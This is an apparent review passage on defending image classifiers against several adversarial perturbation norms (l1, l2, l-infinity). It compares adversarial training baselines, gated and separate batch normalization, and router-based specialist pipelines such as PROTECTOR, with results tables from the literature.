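# Routing and specializing by perturbation type for robustness to several norms

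## Perturbation types and why one network struggles with several

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. Someone who knows the network can often alter the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers can train classifiers to resist perturbations, but most methods only train against a kind chosen in advance. A classifier trained against one kind often fails against another. Some defenses therefore keep separate parameters for each kind and add a router, a component that selects which parameters to use based on the picture. Others train a single set of parameters against every kind at once.

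### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a vector δ with one entry for each pixel value, and a norm measures its size. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the three norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. For the evenly spread change (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the spread change is larger by l1 but smaller by l2 and l-infinity.

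A perturbation type is a set of allowed changes, usually the "ball" of all changes whose norm is at most some radius ε. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 3,072 values per image, each between 0 and 1. The usual radii for it are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for l-infinity. An l-infinity attacker may change every value by 8/255, which gives an l1 norm of about 96, far over the l1 limit. An l1 attacker may change a dozen values from 0 to 1, far exceeding the l-infinity limit. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, point out that researchers choose the radii so that no ball contains another, since otherwise a network robust to the larger ball would also be robust to the smaller one. Some perturbation types are not defined by norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial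 Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also studied small rotations and translations.

### Training against one type and against several

The standard defense is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

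Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of changes the perturbation type allows. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss and moving the change back into S whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does, which matters when one network has to resist several perturbation types.

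With several types, S becomes the union of their sets. The matching measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack of every type. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on any single type, as *S2O* (2026) notes, and it can fall well below it. If a network classifies half the images correctly under l1 attacks and half under l-infinity attacks, its union accuracy is 50% when the halves coincide and zero when they do not overlap.

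Three ways of training one network against the union serve as baselines in most of the literature:

- Averaged training (AVG) attacks each image once per type and trains on all the results.
- Worst-case training (MAX) runs the same attacks but trains only on the one with the highest loss for that image.
- Multi-steepest-descent training (MSD) builds a single perturbation, trying a move in each norm at every step of the attack and keeping the one that raises the loss most.

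Tramèr and Boneh proposed AVG and MAX, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed MSD. Croce and Hein put the cost of AVG and MAX at nearly three times that of training against one type, and the cost of MSD at about twice. Maini and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10 with networks that had seen only one type, at radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 (accuracy in percent):

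| Training | Clean images | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| l1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The network trained on l-infinity keeps most of its robustness against l2 attacks but loses most of it against l1 attacks. Croce and Hein report a stronger version of the same pattern for an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. Its accuracy was 48.1% under l-infinity attacks, 59.8% under l2 and 7.7% under l1, with a union accuracy of 7.7%. They attribute this to how different the perturbations are, since l1 attacks make a few large changes and l-infinity attacks make many tiny ones, with l2 attacks in between. In *RAMP*,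 Jiang and Singh (2024) also identify l1 and l-infinity as the pair that conflicts most. When they trained an l-infinity-trained network further on l1 examples, it lost much of its l-infinity robustness after a single pass through the data.

The network in the l1-only row fails even against l1 attacks, the type it trained on. It does reasonably well against the PGD attack used in its training but collapses under attacks that ignore gradients. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead any attack that follows them, so the defense looks stronger than it is. Training with a better l1 attack removes the failure. Tramèr and Boneh built such an attack, and their l1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.4% accuracy even against l-infinity attacks, though at a radius of 4/255, half the usual one. How well robustness carries over therefore depends on the radii and the quality of the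 attack as well as the norms.

The ranking of the baselines also varies between datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues found that MAX beat AVG, 42.1% to 34.9%, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10, and that both methods were very sensitive to their training settings. Beating a retrained MAX or AVG by a few points is therefore weak evidence that a new defense is better.

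### The trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh proved

Tramèr and Boneh showed that in at least one simple task, no classifier resists both l1 and l-infinity attacks, so poor training does not explain every such failure.

The task has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability (say 95%), and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Any single weak feature is close to useless, but together they are informative. For example, with d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, and the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

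An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04 in the example, can shift every weak feature until the whole group looks like the opposite label, but that budget is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but shifting all the weak ones would take a budget of 10,000 × 0.04 = 400. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists l-infinity attacks, and one that uses only the weak features resists l1 attacks. The theorem shows that no classifier can do both. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error of at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

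The proof compares two attacked inputs. When the label is +1, the l-infinity attacker shifts the weak features, so the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. When the label is −1, the l1 attacker flips the strong feature, which produces the same pattern. The two attacked inputs follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1.

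The bound also holds for a router with two specialists (networks, or parts of networks, that each resist one perturbation type), because the argument applies to any function from inputs to labels. In this task, the router could not determine which attack had produced the input. Separate parameters can help only where attacked images of different types remain distinguishable, or where the difficulty came from the training rather than the data.

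The theorem is also sensitive to the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh gave a setting, with the l-infinity budget cut to 1.5η and the l1 budget raised to 3, in which a classifier gets the union error down to 35%. It replaces the strong feature with its sign before adding it to the weak ones, which limits the effect of any change to that feature. A linear classifier cannot reach this error. In the same setting, no classifier can beat chance against an attacker who splits the budget and applies some of both perturbations to one input, which union accuracy does not cover.

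They found a similar conflict between l-infinity noise and rotations or translations, but warned that their distribution is much simpler than real images. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off they measured was milder than the theorem might suggest. Networks trained on a single type reached 71.0% against l-infinity and 66.2% against l1, so a network with no trade-off could have reached a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. MAX reached 61.1%, which is a real loss of about five points but far from mutual exclusion. Its average accuracy over the two types was 64.1%, close to its union accuracy, so most images were either safe from both attacks or safe from neither.

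On MNIST the damage was greater, partly because of gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and networks trained on l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3 learn a first layer that reacts strongly only to values above 0.3. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a pixel past that threshold, but below it the gradient through these filters is zero, so it doesn't indicate which pixel to push. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding. They appeared to resist l1 and l2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh tried gradient-free attacks, under which the networks classified about half the images correctly.

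Later work extended the analysis to certified robustness, where a proof shows that no perturbation in the set can change the prediction. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) also uses the union error to measure how badly two norms conflict.

### Batch normalization and mixtures of experts

Two standard components recur in the defenses that separate parameters by type. Batch normalization is a layer that keeps the values inside a network on a common scale. In the notation of Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, it transforms the value $x_j$ of channel j into

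$$\hat{x}_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\xi}}+\beta_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time the layer uses running averages that it gathered during training. An ordinary layer has one such pair per channel, so a network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images normalizes all of them with blended statistics. That would do no harm if the statistics were alike, but when Liu and colleagues gave each type its own normalization branch, the running means and variances of the branches came out clearly different.

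A mixture of experts is a network, or a layer of one, with several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a router. In the usual form (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Robust CurveMoE*), the router computes a score for each expert from its input $h$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\pi_1(h),\dots,\pi_K(h)$ that sum to 1. Soft routing runs every expert and mixes the outputs by weight, $\sum_k \pi_k(h)\,E_k(h)$. Hard routing runs only the expert with the largest weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, soft routing blends all three outputs in those proportions, while hard routing returns the first expert's output unchanged. Hard routing takes less compute because the other experts never run, but a small shift in the weights can change which expert is chosen and so replace the whole output. An expert can be as small as a normalization branch or as large as a complete classifier.

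### How much to share

Researchers disagree about how many parameters the competing goals should share. Zhang and Wang describe this as a choice between forcing all robustness behaviors into one parameter configuration and preserving norm-specific behaviors for each input to draw on. In practice, researchers take four positions.

Methods differ in how much of the network they share across perturbation types. Croce and Hein, and Jiang and Singh, share the whole network and improve the training. The gated batch normalization of Liu and colleagues separates only the normalization, with a small gate that weights the branches. Other methods share most of the network and give each expert a small part of its own. The experts in *RoME* (2026) are compact, low-rank additions to a common backbone, while Zhang and Wang duplicate only the few layers that matter most for robustness. Still others share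 nothing and choose or combine whole networks. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) does this with a gate, and PROTECTOR does it by first classifying the perturbation.

Sharing less reduces the interference between types during training, but it makes the defense depend more on combining the parts correctly. Tramèr and Boneh warned that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, an l1 attack that badly fools the l-infinity specialist can outweigh the l1 specialist's correct answer. A router that picks one specialist avoids averaging, but an attacker can try to change which one it picks.

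## Separate batch normalization for each perturbation type

Normalization layers hold a tiny share of a network's parameters. A ResNet-18 normalizes 4,800 channels with four numbers for each, so a second branch in every normalization layer adds 19,200 numbers to a network of about 11 million parameters. If such a small addition could stop perturbation types from interfering with each other, there would be little reason to duplicate whole layers or networks. Separate normalization began as a way to address a narrower problem, the interference of clean images with attacked ones during training.

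### Clean and attacked images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained against l-infinity perturbations of radius 16/255, twice the usual radius for CIFAR-10. They measured robustness with a 2,000-step PGD attack that tried to make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had 20.9% accuracy under this attack. Accuracy rose when they removed some of the clean images from training, and reached 39.2% when they removed all of them.

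To explain this, Xie and Yuille proposed a two-domain hypothesis, in which clean and attacked images come from different distributions. If so, the single mean and variance that a batch normalization layer estimates from the mixture describe neither group well. Xie and Yuille cited earlier work that trained classifiers to separate attacked images from clean ones, and other work showing that attacked images produce noisier features inside a network.

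They tested the hypothesis by putting clean and attacked images in separate batches, each with its own normalization layers, and sharing all other parameters. With the layers for attacked images, the network had 38.3% accuracy under attack, less than a percentage point below the network trained only on attacked images. With the layers for clean images, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% of an ordinary network never trained on attacks.

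The network cannot achieve both figures at once, because the adversarial branch classifies only 64.4% of clean images correctly. Xie and Yuille acknowledged that nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so they chose the branch by hand and reported results for each one separately. A defender cannot choose the branch this way. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the same requirement that clean test images go through the clean branch and attacked ones through the adversarial branch.

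*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced the extra branch to improve accuracy on clean images by training on attacked ones. This goal requires only the clean branch at test time, so there is no need to choose between branches. The paper also noted that one extra branch could be added for each further source of training images, which leads naturally to one branch per perturbation type.

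When there are several perturbation types, no batch normalization branch is safe against all of them, so the defense needs a way to choose a branch for each input. A defender facing only one type can avoid this choice by always using the adversarial branch and accepting the lower clean accuracy.

Two other results from Xie and Yuille show the limits of separate normalization. When they took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they did the reverse, retraining just the normalization layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. New normalization can therefore adapt convolutional filters only if they are already robust. In a network with one normalization branch per perturbation type, the shared filters still have to learn features that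 hold up under every type.

The second result avoids branches by using group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image alone, so clean and attacked images never share a mean or a variance. Xie and Yuille replaced batch normalization with group normalization and trained on the same mixture that had given 20.9%. The network reached 39.0% under attack and 67.5% on clean images, with no branch to choose at test time.

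### The multi-domain hypothesis

Liu and colleagues extended the two-domain idea to several perturbation types. Their multi-domain hypothesis is that clean images and images under l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks come from four different distributions. On this view, averaged training and similar methods do poorly because they use a single set of normalization statistics for all four.

The hypothesis was based partly on Xie and Yuille's findings and partly on the difference in running statistics between type-specific branches. Further support came from an argument based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and from evidence that a small network can tell the perturbation types apart.

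The hypothesis is a claim about real images and need not hold for every classification task. It fails in Tramèr and Boneh's two-label task, where l1-attacked and l-infinity-attacked inputs follow the same distribution, so their separate statistics would be the same. Even when the distributions differ, that difference may not be what harms training, and the experiments at the end of this section bear on this possibility.

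### How gated batch normalization works

Gated batch normalization (GBN) replaces each batch normalization layer with four branches and a gate. The branches correspond to clean images and to the l1, l2 and l-infinity types. Each branch k keeps its own mean $\mu^k$ and variance $(\sigma^k)^2$ for every channel. The gate takes the features x that reach the layer and returns four weights $g_0(x),\dots,g_3(x)$ that sum to 1. Leaving out the scale and shift, the output of the layer is

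$$\hat{x}=\sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k(x)\,\frac{x-\mu^k}{\sqrt{(\sigma^k)^2+\xi}}$$

with ξ as in ordinary batch normalization. This is soft routing, with normalization branches as the experts.

Suppose a channel has the value 1. The clean branch, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, returns 1. The l-infinity branch, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, returns 0.25. If the gate gives the clean branch a weight of 0.1 and the l-infinity branch 0.9, the layer outputs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. If the gate misclassified the image as clean and reversed the weights, the layer would output 0.925, so the next convolution would receive a value almost three times as large from the same features.

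During training the type of every image is known, because the training procedure itself creates the perturbations. Liu and colleagues use this knowledge in two ways. They send each group of images through its own branch, so that the l1 branch, for example, gathers its mean and variance from l1-attacked images only. They also train the gates to predict the type. Training therefore involves two losses, which in simplified notation are

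$$L_{\text{type}}=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(x^{(k)}),k)\big],\qquad L_{\text{class}}=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is an image of type k (or its features, when it is the input to a gate), y is its correct label, f is the whole classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The first loss is small when a gate gives most of its weight to the true type. The second sums the usual classification loss over clean images and the three kinds of attacked images.

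At test time there are no type labels, so every image goes through all four branches, which now use their running averages, and the layer mixes their outputs using the gates' weights. If a gate gives nearly all its weight to the right branch, the layer behaves much as it did in training. If it splits its weight between two branches, the later layers receive a blend of normalized features that they did not receive in training, when each type had its own branch.

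The first gate is convolutional. It scans its input with small filters and can pick up local patterns while the features still resemble the image. The later gates are fully connected, so each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the values they receive. Because every GBN layer has a gate, the network estimates the perturbation type again each time it normalizes. One wrong estimate does not determine the choice for the whole network, though every gate's input comes from the same altered image.

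### What the 2020 experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested GBN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They reported that it beat earlier defenses against several perturbation types by 10 to 20 percentage points. Their main CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20, and they also tried GBN in VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and in a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer. With ResNet-20, the union accuracies over l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks were as follows:

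| Defense | Union accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| GBN, four branches | 48.7 |
| MSD, one shared set of parameters | 37.9 |
| Gated normalization, two branches | 20.7 |

The two-branch network is the more informative comparison for the multi-domain hypothesis. It also has a gate, but it follows Xie and Yuille in separating only clean from attacked images, so all three perturbation types share a branch. It scores 28 points below the four-branch version, which suggests that separating the perturbation types from each other matters more than separating them from clean images. It also scores 17 points below MSD, which has no branches, so extra branches and a gate do not help by themselves, and dividing the data poorly can be worse than not dividing it.

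GBN's lead over MSD is less certain. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for MSD, nine points higher than the GBN paper's figure. The two groups used different networks and sets of attacks, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. But a ResNet-20 in its usual form has only about 0.27 million parameters, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training works poorly on small networks. Part of GBN's lead may therefore come from MSD performing worse than usual in a small network. If so, the case for separate normalization is strongest when the shared part of the network has little spare capacity.

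These results are all from 2020, and they are only as reliable as the attacks used to test the networks. An attack on a gated network has to account for the gates as well as the classifier. Whether the attacks on GBN did so is a separate question from how well the design works when the gates are correct.

A revised version appeared in a journal as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, with a changed author list that includes Haotong Qin. The longer title limits the claim to norm-bounded perturbations. The abstract describes the same design, with several normalization branches and a gate, tested on the same three datasets. It puts less weight on the multi-domain hypothesis and starts from the observation that different perturbation types leave different statistics in batch normalization layers.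 The accuracies in the table come from the 2020 version.

### One detector for the whole network

Three months before GBN appeared, Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, proposed a similar design for classifying videos of human actions. Their MultiBN has three normalization branches: one for clean videos, one for attacks limited by a norm, and one for attacks that someone could carry out physically, such as putting a sticker on an object. They trained the second branch on l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255 and the third on an attack that fills a 30 × 30 rectangle in each 112 × 112 frame with the values that raise the loss most.

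Unlike GBN, MultiBN chooses among branches with a separate network, the detector, which processes the video once and sets the branch weights for every layer. A Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the detector's scores and then turns them into weights that tend to favor one branch. Taking the highest score would block the gradient, but the Gumbel-softmax lets it through, so Lo and Patel can train the detector and the classifier together.

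They also measured what each branch can do alone. In this test the attacker built each perturbation through the same branch that then classified the video (accuracy in percent on UCF-101, a set of videos in 101 classes of action):

| Branch | Clean videos | l-infinity attack | Rectangle attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 |
| Norm-limited attacks | 79.0 | 46.4 | 7.7 |
| Physical attacks | 83.0 | 23.5 | 65.6 |

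Choosing the wrong branch has little effect on accuracy for clean videos, which all three branches handle well, but it lowers accuracy sharply for attacked videos. Under the rectangle attack, accuracy is 65.6% in the right branch and 7.7% in the branch for norm-limited attacks, although both branches use the same convolutional filters. Normalization alone is enough to specialize a network strongly, which is why the choice of branch matters so much.

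Lo and Patel's results show roughly how much accuracy is lost when a learned detector replaces a perfect choice of branch. Union accuracy, which covers clean videos, the two attacks used in training and two unseen attacks, was 40.7% when they picked the correct branch by hand and 34.8% when the detector picked it. Accuracy on clean videos fell from 83.7% to 74.2%. Wrong choices account for only part of this loss, because the detector version also trains the detector and classifier together. Its union accuracy was still twice the 17.3% of averaged training, the best of the shared networks. MAX reached 5.5%, and MSD, which was designed for norms and not for stickers, reached 0.7%.

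The advantage was smaller on images. On CIFAR-10, with the same four kinds of attack and a ResNet-18 classifier, MultiBN had a union accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 33.7% for MAX and 28.1% for averaged training. The gain was clearer on clean images, where MultiBN's accuracy was 94.2%, nearly the same as an undefended network's (94.3%) and well above MAX's (87.7%).

These experiments support separate normalization, but they used perturbations that are easy to tell apart, such as a rectangle of extreme values and faint noise spread over the whole frame. Lo and Patel grouped all norm-limited attacks in one branch because they assumed that the attacks' distributions are fairly similar, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that each norm needs its own branch. Both groups hold that mixing different distributions in one normalization layer does harm, but they disagree about which distributions differ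 enough to matter.

### Which of the separate parameters matter

A normalization branch can have its own statistics, its own scale and shift, or both. Xie and Yuille, and then Liu and colleagues, attributed the benefit of separate branches to their separate statistics. Later work on clean and attacked images points instead to the separate scale and shift.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) compared networks that had separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images with one that shared the batch statistics and separated only the scale and shift parameters. All of them reached high accuracy on both kinds of image. Separate parameters also worked with layer normalization and group normalization, which compute statistics for each image individually and so never mix those of clean and attacked images.

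Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the two effects more fully. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean and l-infinity-attacked CIFAR-10 images in four ways and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of parameter-free attacks for measuring robust accuracy. Where a network had two branches, the table gives the results for the adversarial one (accuracy in percent):

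| What the two groups have separately | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Statistics only | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |
| Scale and shift only | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Both | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |

Separating only the scale and shift gives almost the full benefit at both radii. Separating only the statistics comes close at 8/255 but recovers less than half of the robustness at 16/255. In another experiment at the larger radius, Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics during training, normalizing attacked images with the statistics of clean images and clean images with those of attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% without the swap, which suggests that robustness does not depend on accurate statistics for each group.

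Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with nothing separated shows that mixed training does cause a problem on that dataset, though a weak attack hides it. At 8/255, the network has 49.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack but only 7.0% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille, citing other researchers, had made an exception for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, writing that ordinary batch normalization can handle a mixture of clean and attacked images on them. Liu and colleagues later tested GBN on the same three datasets.

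Zhang and colleagues also questioned the evidence that clean and attacked images have very different statistics. A layer's statistics depend on the scales and shifts in the layers before it. Xie and Yuille had compared two branches that had each learned their own scales and shifts, so their comparison mixed the effects of the images and the parameters. When Zhang and colleagues computed both sets of statistics with the same scales and shifts, the two sets were close. Random noise of the same size moved the statistics about as far from those of clean images as an attack did. The same objection applies to comparisons between l1, l2 and l-infinity branches if each branch has learned its own scales and shifts.

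Zhang and colleagues attributed the conflict to two tasks rather than two domains. In their account, classifying clean images and resisting attacks make different demands on a network, and reserving a few parameters for each task relieves the conflict, whether or not those parameters are in normalization layers. They tested only clean images and l-infinity attacks, so the experiment does not show whether the same explanation holds across l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. If it does, separate branches would still help, but for a different reason from the one Liu and colleagues gave, and other small type-specific components could provide the same benefit.

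The choice of which parts of batch normalization to separate would also change how much depends on the router. In the network with a separate scale and shift, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 44.6% with the adversarial set and 0.04% with the clean set, so sending an attacked image to the clean set removes nearly all the protection. In the network that separates only the statistics, robust accuracy at that radius is 43.0% through either branch, and the clean branch classifies 89.2% of clean images correctly. A defender could therefore use the clean branch for every image, without a router, and lose about three points of robust accuracy compared with separating everything. This no longer works at 16/255, where the clean branch's accuracy under AutoAttack falls to zero.

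## Classifying the perturbation and choosing a specialist network

In a network with separate normalization branches, the perturbation types still share the convolutional filters, so training against one type can damage features needed for robustness to another. Training a separate network against each type alone removes this interference. A router then either sends the image to one of these networks or combines their outputs.

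### The PROTECTOR pipeline

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, proposed a defense called PROTECTOR, which classifies an image in two stages. A type classifier C first predicts which perturbation type the image carries. A specialist network M, adversarially trained against that type, then predicts the label. The output for an image x is

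$$F(x)=M_{C(x)}(x)$$

PROTECTOR uses hard routing, so if the type classifier outputs "l1", the l1 specialist's label is final, even if the l2 and l-infinity specialists would both have given a different one. PROTECTOR makes one decision for the whole image, whereas gated batch normalization estimates the type again in every normalization layer.

Maini, Chen and colleagues argue that a single network trained against several perturbation types remains clearly weaker against each type than a specialist network trained for that type alone. If a router can recognize the type, it can recover the specialists' accuracy. As evidence that the type can be recognized, they prove for a toy task that different types produce different distributions of attacked images, and they report experiments on norm-limited attacks and common image corruptions.

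On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defenses based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. This margin depends partly on how well the earlier defenses performed in the comparison, since MSD's reported union accuracy varies widely between papers.

Using completely separate networks takes far more storage than the branch designs, since three ResNet-18 specialists have about 33 million parameters, not counting the type classifier. Training is less of an obstacle, because three specialists take about as much compute to train as one network with averaged training. To cover a fourth perturbation type later, a defender can keep the existing specialists, train one more and retrain the type classifier. A shared network would need further training against all four types, or it might lose robustness to the first three.

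### What perfect and misled routers would achieve

Results from Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper show how much a router could gain or lose. They trained three CIFAR-10 networks, each against a single norm, and attacked each network with all three types (accuracy in percent):

| Training | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 only | 22.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| l2 only | 34.2 | 51.0 | 19.3 |
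| l-infinity only | 17.9 | 50.3 | 42.1 |

If a router always identifies the type correctly and picks the network trained on it, accuracy is 22.3% under l1 attacks, 51.0% under l2 and 42.1% under l-infinity, an average of 38.5%. Union accuracy can be no higher than 22.3%, the lowest of the three. Tramèr and Boneh consider the average the clearest way to show trade-offs between types, but prefer the union for security because a real attacker can pick the worst perturbation for each image.

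The l2-trained network is almost 12 points better against l1 attacks than the l1-trained network, so a router should send l1 attacks to it. Doing so raises the average to 42.4% and the limit on union accuracy to 34.2%. In general, a router should choose the network that best resists the attack, which may not be the one trained on that type of attack.

Now suppose an attacker can make the router choose any network. The attacker would send l1 attacks to the l-infinity-trained network, and l2 and l-infinity attacks to the l1-trained one. The table below compares the cases (accuracy in percent):

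| Networks and routing | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Average | Union, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, matched by type | 22.3 | 51.0 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 22.3 |
| All three, best network for each attack | 34.2 | 51.0 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 34.2 |
| All three, worst network for each attack | 17.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Without the l1-trained network, worst choice | 17.9 | 50.3 | 19.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |

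Most of the damage from bad routing comes from the l1-trained network. A router that always makes the best choice never uses this network, so removing it does not change its results. Under the worst choices, removing it raises the average from 6.3% to 29.2%. Adding a specialist therefore gives the router another network to choose wrongly, and a weak specialist can do more harm than good.

The figures for bad routing apply only if a perturbation can mislead the router and still harm the chosen network as much as one aimed at that network alone. If these two aims conflict, accuracy will be higher. Accuracy may be lower if the attacker can pick a different network for each image instead of sending every image to the same one.

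Some routing mistakes reduce accuracy much more than others. Sending an l2 attack to the l-infinity-trained network lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. Sending an l-infinity attack to the l2-trained network lowers it by 22.8 points, and sending it to the l1-trained network lowers it by all 42.1 points, to zero. If mistakes fall on images at random, the router can send about 35% of l-infinity attacks to the l2-trained network, or about 19% to the l1-trained network, before accuracy on them drops below 34.2%, the limit that l1 attacks already set. A router's overall accuracy at naming the type is therefore a poor guide to how much its mistakes reduce robustness.

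### When specialists are worth choosing between

Even perfect routing between Liu and colleagues' three networks would not have beaten the shared network they trained with MSD. The same calculation for two earlier papers shows when routing has something to gain. In each case, the router's limit is the lowest accuracy that remains after every attack goes to the network that best resists it (accuracy in percent, on CIFAR-10):

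| Source of the networks | Limit for a perfect router | Shared network in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, three types | 34.2 | 37.9 (MSD) |
| Maini and colleagues, three types | 46.6 | 47.0 (MSD) |
| Tramèr and Boneh, l1 and l-infinity | 66.2 | 61.1 (MAX) |

The rows used different networks, radii and attacks, so results can only be compared within a row. In all three rows, l1 attacks limit how well the router can do. The l1-trained networks in the first two rows were poor even against l1 attacks, so l2-trained networks had to be used instead. Tramèr and Boneh trained with a better l1 attack and got a much stronger l1 specialist. Theirs is the only row where a perfect router could beat the shared network, by up to five points.

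The 2019 results from Maini and colleagues are also evidence that a specialist is not always the strongest network for its own type. Their MSD network, which was trained on several types, beat all of their single-norm networks under l1 and l2 attacks and was behind only under l-infinity attacks, by 2.7 points. Training on several types can help with each of them, and training a separate network for each type loses that benefit.

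PROTECTOR's reported gain depends on good specialists as well as good routing. If MSD did as well in PROTECTOR's comparison as it had in 2019, a five-point gain over it would put PROTECTOR above 52% on CIFAR-10. No router could reach this with the 2019 single-norm networks, because choosing among them could give at most 46.6%.

### Why an attacker might face a trade-off

A pipeline with a router gives an attacker two networks to fool. Maini, Chen and colleagues argue theoretically that this makes the attack harder, because fooling the type classifier conflicts with fooling the specialist that comes after it. The argument rests on four premises, here for an attacker limited to l-infinity changes and a defense with l1 and l-infinity specialists:

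1. Harmful l-infinity and l1 perturbations look different, so the type classifier normally recognizes the attack and calls the l-infinity specialist.
2. The l-infinity specialist resists l-infinity changes, so an attack that the type classifier recognizes usually fails.
3. The attacker must therefore make the type classifier output "l1", which means changing the perturbation so that it resembles an l1 attack.
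4. The l1 specialist resists l1 attacks, so the more the perturbation resembles one, the less likely it is to fool that specialist.

The first two premises already give a guarantee. Let $a_p$ be the specialist's accuracy under attacks of type p, and let $m_p$ be the share of images for which an attacker limited to type p can make the router choose another specialist. The pipeline can fail on an image only if the right specialist fails or the attacker can misroute the image, so

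$$\text{accuracy under type } p \;\ge\; a_p-m_p$$

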